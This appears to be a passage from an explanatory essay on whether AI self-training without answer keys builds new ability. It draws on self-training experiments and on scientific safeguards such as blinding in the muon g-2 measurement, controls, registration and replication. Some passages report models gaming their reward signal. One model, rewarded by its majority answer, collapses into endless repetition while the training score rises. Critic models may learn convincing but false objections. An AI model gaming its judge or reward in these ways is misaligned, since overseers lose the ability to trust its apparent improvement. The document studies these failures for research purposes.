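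They analyze a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so an answer scores highly if the model was already likely to produce it. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers, and training shifts it toward the higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the current model.

The theorem concerns how sure the final model is of its own likeliest answer. After T rounds, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

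(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its two most likely answers, both taken over all questions and rounds. The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update. κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer, so it equals 2 if p is always one half.

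Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the first term in the bound. The second term, which contains the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.1, each extra round divides this term by almost 6. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model.

But the correct answer does not appear in the theorem. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 418 in 40% of its attempts, 408 in 35% and 400 in 25%. For one setting of the penalty, an exact update squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%.

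| Rounds | 418 (wrong) | 408 (right) | 400 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

After five rounds the model is almost certain of the wrong answer, as the theorem would lead us to expect. If the right answer, 408, had started at 40% and 418 at 35%, the model would have become almost certain of 408 instead. Squaring never changes which answer is most probable, so the result depends on which answer the starting model ranked first, however unsure it was.

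This still explains how self-rewarding can help. Suppose a model's most likely answer is right on 60% of questions, but the model is right in only 45% of its attempts because it often gives a less likely answer. Self-rewarding can raise its accuracy to about 60% without outside information, an effect AI researchers call sharpening. To go further, it would have to change which answer is most likely on some questions, and an exact update of this kind can't do that.

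### Why the older model won with more attempts

Sharpening can look like new ability if researchers count only the first attempt. Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is right, can help tell the two apart. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the rate for A to 50% but lowers the rate for B to 0.5%. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model solves 52% of the problems on average and the old model 36%. With 64 attempts, the old model solves 86% and the trained model 64%, because both nearly always solve A and the old model is more likely to solve B.

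Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this crossover in an experiment with an exact checker. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model saw two examples of how to transform a piece of text, such as a name or a date, and had to write a short program that did the same. Strozzi generated each task from a known program and could check any candidate by running it on further examples. In each round of self-training, Strozzi trained the next version of the model only on the current version's correct programs.

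Over two rounds of self-training, the share of easy tasks solved within eight attempts rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, averaged over four separate training runs. On hard tasks, some of which needed longer programs than any in the model's initial training data, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The table compares the model before and after both rounds in one run, with 200 tasks of each kind.

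| Tasks | Attempts | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The older model was ahead at 64 attempts in all four runs. A likely reason is that the solutions a model already writes often are also the most frequent among its correct programs, so training on those programs makes common solutions more common and rare ones rarer. A flawed judge can't be the reason, because the checker made no mistakes.

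The training is still useful to anyone who can't check 64 programs, because the share of easy tasks that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25.5% to 38%. But someone with a fast checker and enough computing time would have done better with the older model.

A program could also pass the checker by fitting the two visible examples without being right in general. Within 64 attempts, the older model found a fitting program for 79% of the easy tasks but a correct one for only 68%. On the other 11%, every program that fitted was wrong, so choosing among them could not give a correct one, just as a scientist cannot find the true theory by choosing from a bad lot.

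Strozzi describes that gap as a limit that no amount of selection or self-training can overcome, but the data don't support a claim that strong. A correct program that the model writes once in 100 attempts on average has a 53% chance of not appearing in 64 attempts. Strozzi also used only one small model and two rounds of training.

### Training on small puzzles and testing on large ones

A model that has gained real ability should be able to solve harder problems than those it practiced on. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is who from their statements. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight.

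The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In the simplest method, a model wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. The researchers discarded solutions on which the model's verdicts were too evenly split, then trained it to prefer the ones it had judged correct. In other versions, they repeated the process, had the model revise its solutions using its own feedback, or then trained it on puzzles with four or five people. For comparison, they trained models with the true answers.

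| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Small puzzles, own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Small puzzles, true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Small then medium puzzles, own verdicts | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Small then medium puzzles, true answers | 53.3% | 28.2% |

Training on its own verdicts gave the model about 62% of the improvement it got from training on the true answers, both with and without the medium puzzles. It also became better at puzzles much larger than any it had trained on, but repeating the process brought smaller and smaller gains. When the model trained on its own verdicts for the small puzzles and the true answers only for the medium ones, it also reached 53.3%, so outside information at the later stage was enough to make up the whole difference.

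When the 12-billion-parameter model revised its own solutions, its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with the true answers. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision and often changed right solutions into wrong ones. Self-training therefore seems to depend on how well a model can already find its own mistakes, and the remaining gap between self-training and training with the true answers may close as models improve.

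Qi and colleagues also found that accuracy with 32 attempts barely changed, so they think self-training mostly made the models more confident in solutions they could already find. The gains were much smaller when the training questions included proofs and other open-ended problems. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by only 1.6 points on one standard set of maths problems.

### How much improvement appears when nothing has changed

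Comparing accuracy before and after training doesn't show which problems a model learned to solve. Researchers therefore look for problems that it never solved before training and solved at least once afterwards. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked this method by testing the same untrained model twice, with 128 attempts at each problem. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems from a difficult American maths competition in the first test, but solved seven of them in the second.

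All seven were single lucky successes. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. After those failures, it still has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts, which a researcher could easily mistake for learning.

Requiring at least two successes is not enough, because the untrained model still met that requirement on about 6% of the problems it had missed. Xu and colleagues instead combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and used a statistical test for each problem. When they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, this method correctly found no improvements.

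They then trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for three rounds. One copy learned from its own solutions that matched its majority answer, another from its own solutions that matched the true answer, and a third from correct solutions written by a larger model. The researchers looked especially at 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

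| Source of solutions | How the researchers selected them | Change in accuracy, by run | Rare problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 points | 0–2 of 22 |
| The model itself | True answer | +1.8 points | 2 of 22 |
| Larger model | True answer | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 points | 8–11 of 22 |

An answer key selected the solutions in both the second and third rows, so the quality of judging was the same. The larger model helped because it supplied solutions that the smaller one rarely or never wrote. Of the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, five improved with the larger model's solutions and two with self-training, but this difference could be due to chance.

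Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. The researchers collected 1,163 problems that it solved about half the time, where changes are easiest to see. Training on its own correct solutions moved 106 of them from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with about eight for an untrained model tested the same number of times. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points.

Another version used the model's majority answer as the reward, and in all three runs the model ended up repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 78% to 85% during training, while the share of test answers that ran on until they were cut off rose from 47% to 96%. Someone who watched only the training signal would have thought the model was improving.

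Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to short training of this kind, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They don't claim that self-training can never produce new abilities.

### Training that went beyond the starting point

Other methods have raised a model's accuracy after ordinary training had stopped helping. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on hard maths problems until it no longer improved. They then had the model write a solution, receive written feedback and revise its work, and rewarded it if the final answer was correct.

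The feedback came from a second copy of the model. A model often can't find the mistake in its own solution until it sees a correct one to compare. Wu and Raghunathan trained the second copy, which couldn't see correct solutions, to give the same feedback as a copy that was shown them.

The model's first attempts improved too, even without feedback at test time. On problems the original Qwen3 had failed in all 32 attempts, first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. On problems it had solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra training by the ordinary method brought no gain.

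Most of this improvement didn't depend on the special feedback. When the model gave itself feedback without seeing a correct solution, its first-attempt accuracy across both sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained copy was used. The reward still depended on the true final answer, so this was not a closed loop. First-attempt accuracy also can't show whether the model learned to solve problems that it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

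Feedback can also change which solutions a model proposes. On the hardest questions in a science benchmark, an unmodified model got 1.5% right on its own and 2.1% after up to 20 rounds of its own feedback. With feedback from the trained copy, it got 21%. The model could write the right solutions in response to precise criticism, although it almost never wrote them unprompted. Some of what looks like missing ability is therefore a failure to try the right approach.

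Stronger evidence of new ability comes from ProRL (Liu et al., 2025), which Strozzi treats as the main counterexample. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks for thousands of steps. The training penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, which they periodically reset. The trained model succeeded more often than the starting model at every number of attempts they tested, and it solved some problems that the starting model had never solved. Strozzi replies that zero successes can be a sampling accident. In Strozzi's own data, types of task that seemed impossible in small samples had success rates of 5% to 38% in larger ones. That explains some apparent breakthroughs, but not why the trained model did better at every number of attempts.

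Judges can also improve by self-training. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images. They had the model describe images and then rewrite descriptions with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong number of objects, so they could assume the unaltered descriptions were better. For questions with short answers, they treated the model's majority answer as the better one. Over four rounds, the model's accuracy rose from 38% to 54% on one benchmark, despite a fall in the third round, and from 50% to 54% on another.

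Planting mistakes works for the same reason as building Strozzi's tasks from known programs. Constructing a problem from its answer is often easier than solving it, so a model can produce its own partial answer key. But the key covers only mistakes the model can think of, so an error it doesn't recognize can appear in both descriptions.

### Rare answers and missing answers

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish answers a model rarely gives from answers it never gives. Self-training reliably makes a model better at giving answers it already gives fairly often. It is much less reliable with answers the model gives once in several hundred attempts, and may make some of them rarer. The clearest gains on problems with such rare answers came when a larger model supplied solutions, a reward based on true answers guided a long search, or precise feedback led the model to try something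 else.

No experiment can show that a model could never produce an answer. Even after 1,408 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about once in 470 attempts. An answer that appears once in a million attempts is practically out of reach for someone who can make only 100. Training that made it appear once in ten attempts would in practice add a new ability, even if a theorist could say that the model had it all along.

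This is especially true of problems with many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. If training on short problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed in about 35% of attempts. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that no feasible number of attempts would have solved before. This may partly explain why practice on small logic puzzles helped with larger ones, although results with 32 attempts barely changed, which suggests that the effect there was modest.

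If one of the ten steps required an idea the model never produces, raising the other nine to 100% would still leave the chance of success at zero. Similarly, more careful work on gemmules would not have given Darwin the idea he missed.

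## Which scientific practices exposed shared error

Scientists can't look directly for a mistake they all share, because none of them knows it is there. But they can arrange their work so that some kinds of mistake show up even if nobody suspects them. They have developed several ways of doing this, most of which work without an answer key.

### Blind analysis

Blind analysis guards against correcting an experiment until the result looks right and then stopping, a habit Birge described in measurements of the speed of light. Physicists add a secret number to their data before analyzing it, so they can't tell whether a correction brings the result closer to the value they expect.

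The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab took this practice unusually far. A muon is a short-lived particle like an electron but about 207 times heavier. It acts as a tiny magnet. The number g describes the magnet's strength, and the simplest quantum theory predicts that g is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise g slightly, and physicists call (g − 2)/2 the muon's anomaly. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a gap between the measured and calculated anomaly could reveal them. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a gap of about 2.4 parts per million.

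The Fermilab physicists stored muons in a magnetic ring and used a digital clock to time how fast their magnetic axes turned. Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon*, explain that two Fermilab employees from outside the collaboration set this clock to a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 million ticks per second, instead of 40 million. The possible rates spanned 50 parts per million, about 20 times the gap the physicists hoped to confirm or refute.

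Six groups then analyzed the data separately. Because the clock error was the same for all of them, they could still have copied one another. To prevent this, each group's software added a second secret offset, usually between −24 and +24 parts per million. A group that adjusted its work to match another group's figure would have disagreed with that group once both removed their offsets. After finishing their analyses, the groups switched to a common offset and compared results. They learned the clock's true rate only after deciding to publish.

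Isaac describes blinding as a way to turn bias into noise. A blinded group that still steered its result toward the expected value would in fact steer it toward a random point, so the results of six such groups would scatter instead of agreeing on the same wrong number.

Blinding doesn't catch mistakes that have nothing to do with expectations. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) report in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that they later found a sign error in one of their corrections and refined two others. Together, the changes moved their second published result by 98 parts per billion, almost half its uncertainty. They settled these changes before unblinding the last and largest dataset, so they couldn't have chosen them to suit its result.

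In AI training, blinding would require hiding from the judge which answer is newer or which model wrote it, and hiding the results from developers until they have decided how to analyze them. This would require an independent party to keep the information hidden, but not an answer key.

### What became of the muon discrepancy

Fermilab's first result, in 2021, agreed with Brookhaven's. The two results combined differed from the theoretical value by 4.2 standard deviations, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 37,000 tries. The table gives the anomaly multiplied by 100 billion.

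| Value | Anomaly | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Fermilab's first measurement, 2021 | 116,592,040 | 54 |
| Theory, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| All measurements combined, final | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

Later data changed the measured value only slightly, but the theoretical value rose by 223. That left a gap of 38 ± 63, so *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) found no conflict between theory and experiment.

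The change came from one part of the calculation, the effect of short-lived particles made of quarks. In 2020 physicists estimated this effect from experiments that collide electrons with positrons and count the particles that come out. A later collision experiment, CMD-3, found a higher rate than the earlier ones. Lattice calculations, which use supercomputers to work out the effect from the basic theory of quarks, also gave a higher figure. Aliberti and colleagues decided that the collision experiments disagreed too much to average, and used the lattice results instead.

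Unlike the measurement, the old estimate was also not made blind. Keshavarzi, Nomura and colleagues (2024), in *Muon g-2*, point out that the teams combining the collision data could see the result while making choices that affected it. One way of weighting the data favored an experiment with low rates, and another favored one with high rates. Two leading teams' estimates of the largest contribution differed by about as much as the final uncertainty. Keshavarzi and colleagues therefore designed a scheme in which an outsider chooses secret numbers that distort the combined data until the analysis is complete. Bias in these choices probably wasn't the main reason for the low estimate, though, because CMD-3's data are several standard deviations above the earlier data however analysts combine them.

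Some lattice physicists already analyzed their data blind. *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024) describes five groups that each received data multiplied by a different hidden factor.

Physicists still don't know why the collision experiments disagree. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) gives a prediction half a standard deviation from the measurement. *Precision Physics with Muons* (2026) reports that estimates from collision data still imply a gap of about five standard deviations. *Muon and Tau Anomalies* (2026) uses recent collision data and finds a gap of 86 ± 41, or about two standard deviations. Blinding kept the expected answer from influencing the measurement, but physicists needed other methods to show that the expected answer was in doubt.

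### Independent methods

A second method helps to the extent that it goes wrong for different reasons. Suppose three methods each miss a certain error 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that a shared problem makes all three miss it in 10% of cases, and that in the other cases each fails independently about 11% of the time. Each method still misses the error 20% of the time, but all three now miss it in about 10% of cases. Even using 100 such methods would not reduce that rate below 10%.

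The same limit applies to averages. If n measurements each have a typical error s, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 measurements reduces the error to a tenth of s if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about half of s if the correlation is 0.25. Averaging four independent measurements would give about the same reduction as the correlated 100.

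By this standard, Fermilab's agreement with Brookhaven was weaker evidence than it might seem, because Fermilab reused Brookhaven's ring magnet and much of its method. The detectors and the muon beam were different, so the agreement still ruled out many faults. A planned experiment at J-PARC in Japan will be a better check. *Precision Physics with Muons* describes a ring that is about 20 times smaller and doesn't need the electric fields that focused Fermilab's muons. The experiment's target precision is 450 parts per billion, though, so it could miss an error that matters at Fermilab's precision of 127 parts per billion.

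AI developers would need judges that fail for different reasons, such as one that reads a program and another that runs it. The judges can work without an answer key, but, as Zhou's panel showed, developers need some questions with known answers to check whether the judges' errors differ.

### Controls and randomization

Controls expose improvements that would have happened anyway. Angina is chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. In the 1950s, surgeons treated it by tying off two arteries in the chest, which they hoped would send more blood to the heart. Most patients reported less pain afterwards, and surgeons who compared patients before and after the operation concluded that it worked.

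In 1959 Leonard Cobb and colleagues tested the operation on 17 patients. After exposing the arteries, the surgeon opened an envelope containing a random instruction to tie them or leave them alone. The patients didn't know which operation they had received. Five of the eight whose arteries were tied reported substantial improvement, but so did five of the nine whose arteries were left alone. Grey Dimond and colleagues found much the same with 18 patients the next year, and surgeons soon gave up the operation.

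Angina gets better and worse by itself, and people are most likely to agree to surgery when it is bad. Patients also expect to feel better after an operation. Both affected every before-and-after comparison, so more such comparisons would only have made surgeons more confident. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the operation worked had never been severely tested, because the comparisons would probably have shown improvement even if the operation did nothing.

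The patients in Cobb's trial whose arteries were left untied had the same reasons to improve, so the trial could reveal the error even though nobody knew how much pain each patient should feel. Without randomization, the two groups might differ in ways that nobody has thought to measure. With random assignment, such differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Cobb's groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the trial showed that improvement after surgery was poor evidence that tying the arteries helped.

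As a control, Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice and found "new" abilities the second time. Developers can run similar controls by training comparable copies with random rewards or by retesting an unchanged model. These controls need no answer key, but they need a measure of success that training can't inflate. Otherwise, developers can learn only that training raised the score.

### Registration in advance

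Researchers who studied the serotonin-transporter gene could choose among many analyses after seeing their results, and readers of the published papers couldn't tell whether they had. Registration exposes such choices because it creates a dated public record of a study's main outcome.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, two (8%) did.

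Other changes could also explain the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Because registration arrived at about the same time for all the trials, Kaplan and Irvin couldn't fully separate its effect from those of other changes. They checked two alternatives and found that the share of trials using a placebo hadn't changed, and that industry-funded trials were no more likely to find a benefit. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented many of those benefits as the main result, so registration probably caused at least part of the fall.

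Some psychology journals review and provisionally accept studies, called registered reports, before the researchers collect any data. The journals then publish the results whether or not they support the hypothesis. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

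Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and more than half of these reports repeated earlier studies. But even among the reports that tested new hypotheses, only half of the results were positive. The 96% is also implausible even without this comparison. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers should get positive results only 80% of the time even if all their hypotheses are true. Ordinary papers must therefore leave out many negative results, unless psychologists almost always test true hypotheses with very large samples.

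For AI training, developers would have to state in advance, in a record they can't change afterwards, which test, which model version and how many runs will count. This doesn't require an answer key.

### Replication

Repeating a study can expose lucky results and mistakes made by one team. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes the largest recent attempt. Researchers collected new data to test 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of their samples were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. The researchers found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%.

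Other researchers have checked published results without collecting new data. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes a project in which more than 450 people reanalyzed the data behind 100 papers in their own way. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a more basic check, in which teams tried to reproduce the exact results of 64 recent articles in one leading journal.

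| What the checkers did | Success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Started from the authors' final dataset | Fully reproduced the article's results | 58% |
| Started from the raw data | Fully reproduced the article's results | 28% |
| Reanalyzed the same data in their own way | Reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyzed the same data in their own way | Found an effect of nearly the same size | 34% |
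| Collected new data | Found a significant effect in the original direction | 55% |

These rates measure different things, and a failure doesn't show that the original claim was false. The 55% also depends on the definition of success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* tried 13 definitions, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. Some results were bound to look weaker the second time, because the researchers chose only positive claims to replicate, and luck helps make a result positive. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) concludes that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle a claim. When the reanalysis combined the two studies and corrected for likely bias in the original, its estimates were much closer to the replication's result.

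Replication is less useful for exposing errors built into the method, such as Millikan's wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The replicators used the original materials where they could, so a questionnaire that measured the wrong thing in the original study probably did so again in the replication.

In AI training, replication would mean repeating a run with new random seeds and new problems, preferably with a different team running it. Checking whether a gain recurs requires no answer key, but a biased judge may produce the same false gain every time.

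### Rewards for criticism and rival groups

All these practices take time that scientists could spend on new discoveries, so they depend on someone who is willing to pay for checking. About ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer replication grants, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

AI developers could similarly reward a second model for finding faults. But if the model is rewarded whenever the judge accepts an objection, it may learn to produce convincing but false objections. Developers would therefore need an independent way to confirm each fault, though they would not need an answer key for the whole task.

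Rival groups also provide criticism and keep unpopular ideas under study. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tests whichever treatment seems better and shares the results with some or all of the others. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early ones can persuade the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that share less take longer to agree but more often agree on the better treatment.

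In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that limiting communication in Zollman's model improves reliability mainly when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, small samples or little difference between the treatments. Otherwise, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. The model therefore supports keeping rival hypotheses under study on hard questions, but not secrecy in general. The AI equivalent would be to train several models separately for a long time before combining their results, which requires the models to be independent but doesn't require an answer key.

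### How competition can select poor methods

Competition can also make science less reliable. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modeled 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A laboratory detects a true effect with probability W and puts effort e into avoiding mistakes. Its chance of a false positive is

α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

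Effort (e) reduces false positives but takes time, so a laboratory starts a new study in each round with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. The laboratories begin with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate α of 5%. A new positive result earns one point and a negative result earns nothing. An old laboratory then closes, and the highest scorer in a random sample founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes.

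The table shows what these formulas imply for a laboratory over 100 rounds if W stays at 0.8.

| Effort | New studies | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 6 | 19 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

The laboratory that makes the least effort gets almost nine times as many positive results as the most careful one. In the simulations, careless laboratories had more successors, so effort fell toward the minimum and false results multiplied, although no laboratory was trying to cheat.

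Smaldino and McElreath then added replication. A laboratory earned half a point for repeating another's study and lost 100 points if another laboratory failed to replicate one of its results. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because the highest scorers were still careless laboratories that nobody had caught.

The model leaves out a lot, including how scientists judge one another's methods and what universities consider in hiring besides the number of papers. Smaldino and McElreath also collected reviews of social and behavioral research from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no clear improvement over 50 years. This suggests scientists had little incentive to use larger samples, but it isn't evidence of the steep decline in the model.

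A developer who keeps whichever model gets the most answers approved creates similar pressure. To counter it, the developer would have to reward performance on a random sample of answers that they check thoroughly, using an answer key or an auditor that the models haven't learned to satisfy.

### How false claims become accepted

In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016), Silas Nissen and colleagues modeled what happens when negative results go unpublished. In their model, scientists test one claim repeatedly, and readers update their confidence after each published result. Readers accept the claim as fact once their confidence passes a high threshold and reject it once their confidence falls below a low one. The outcome depends on these thresholds, the readers' initial confidence, the experiments' false positive and false negative rates, and the share of negative results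 that journals publish.

Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of supporting a false claim and a 20% chance of failing to support a true one. Readers start by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true, accept it if that probability reaches 99.9%, and reject it if it falls to 0.1%. Each positive result multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Each negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. All positive results are published, and readers don't allow for the negative results that aren't.

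| Negative results published | Positive share of published results, if the claim is false | Chance that readers accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 21% | 6% |
| 10% | 34% | about 40% |
| 5% | 51% | about 90% |

The experimenters in this example make no more mistakes than usual, and readers reason correctly about the results they see. More experiments don't help if journals leave out the same share of negative results, because the published record stays just as misleading.

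When the false positive rate is 5%, readers' confidence in a false claim tends to rise if journals publish fewer than about 9% of negative results. Flexible analysis makes this worse by raising the false positive rate. If the real rate is 20% but readers still assume 5%, their confidence tends to rise if journals publish fewer than about 44% of negative results.

Nissen and colleagues found that the community would make fewer mistakes if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. That change seems plausible when a surprising failure is newsworthy. But a claim's popularity can also discourage people who have evidence against it, as happened to the biologists who first counted 46 human chromosomes.

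Self-training can hide failures in the same way if developers keep only the answers that a judge approves. They would also need to record the rejected answers and failed runs. This takes no answer key, but someone independent of the judge would have to examine a sample to see whether the rejections were justified.
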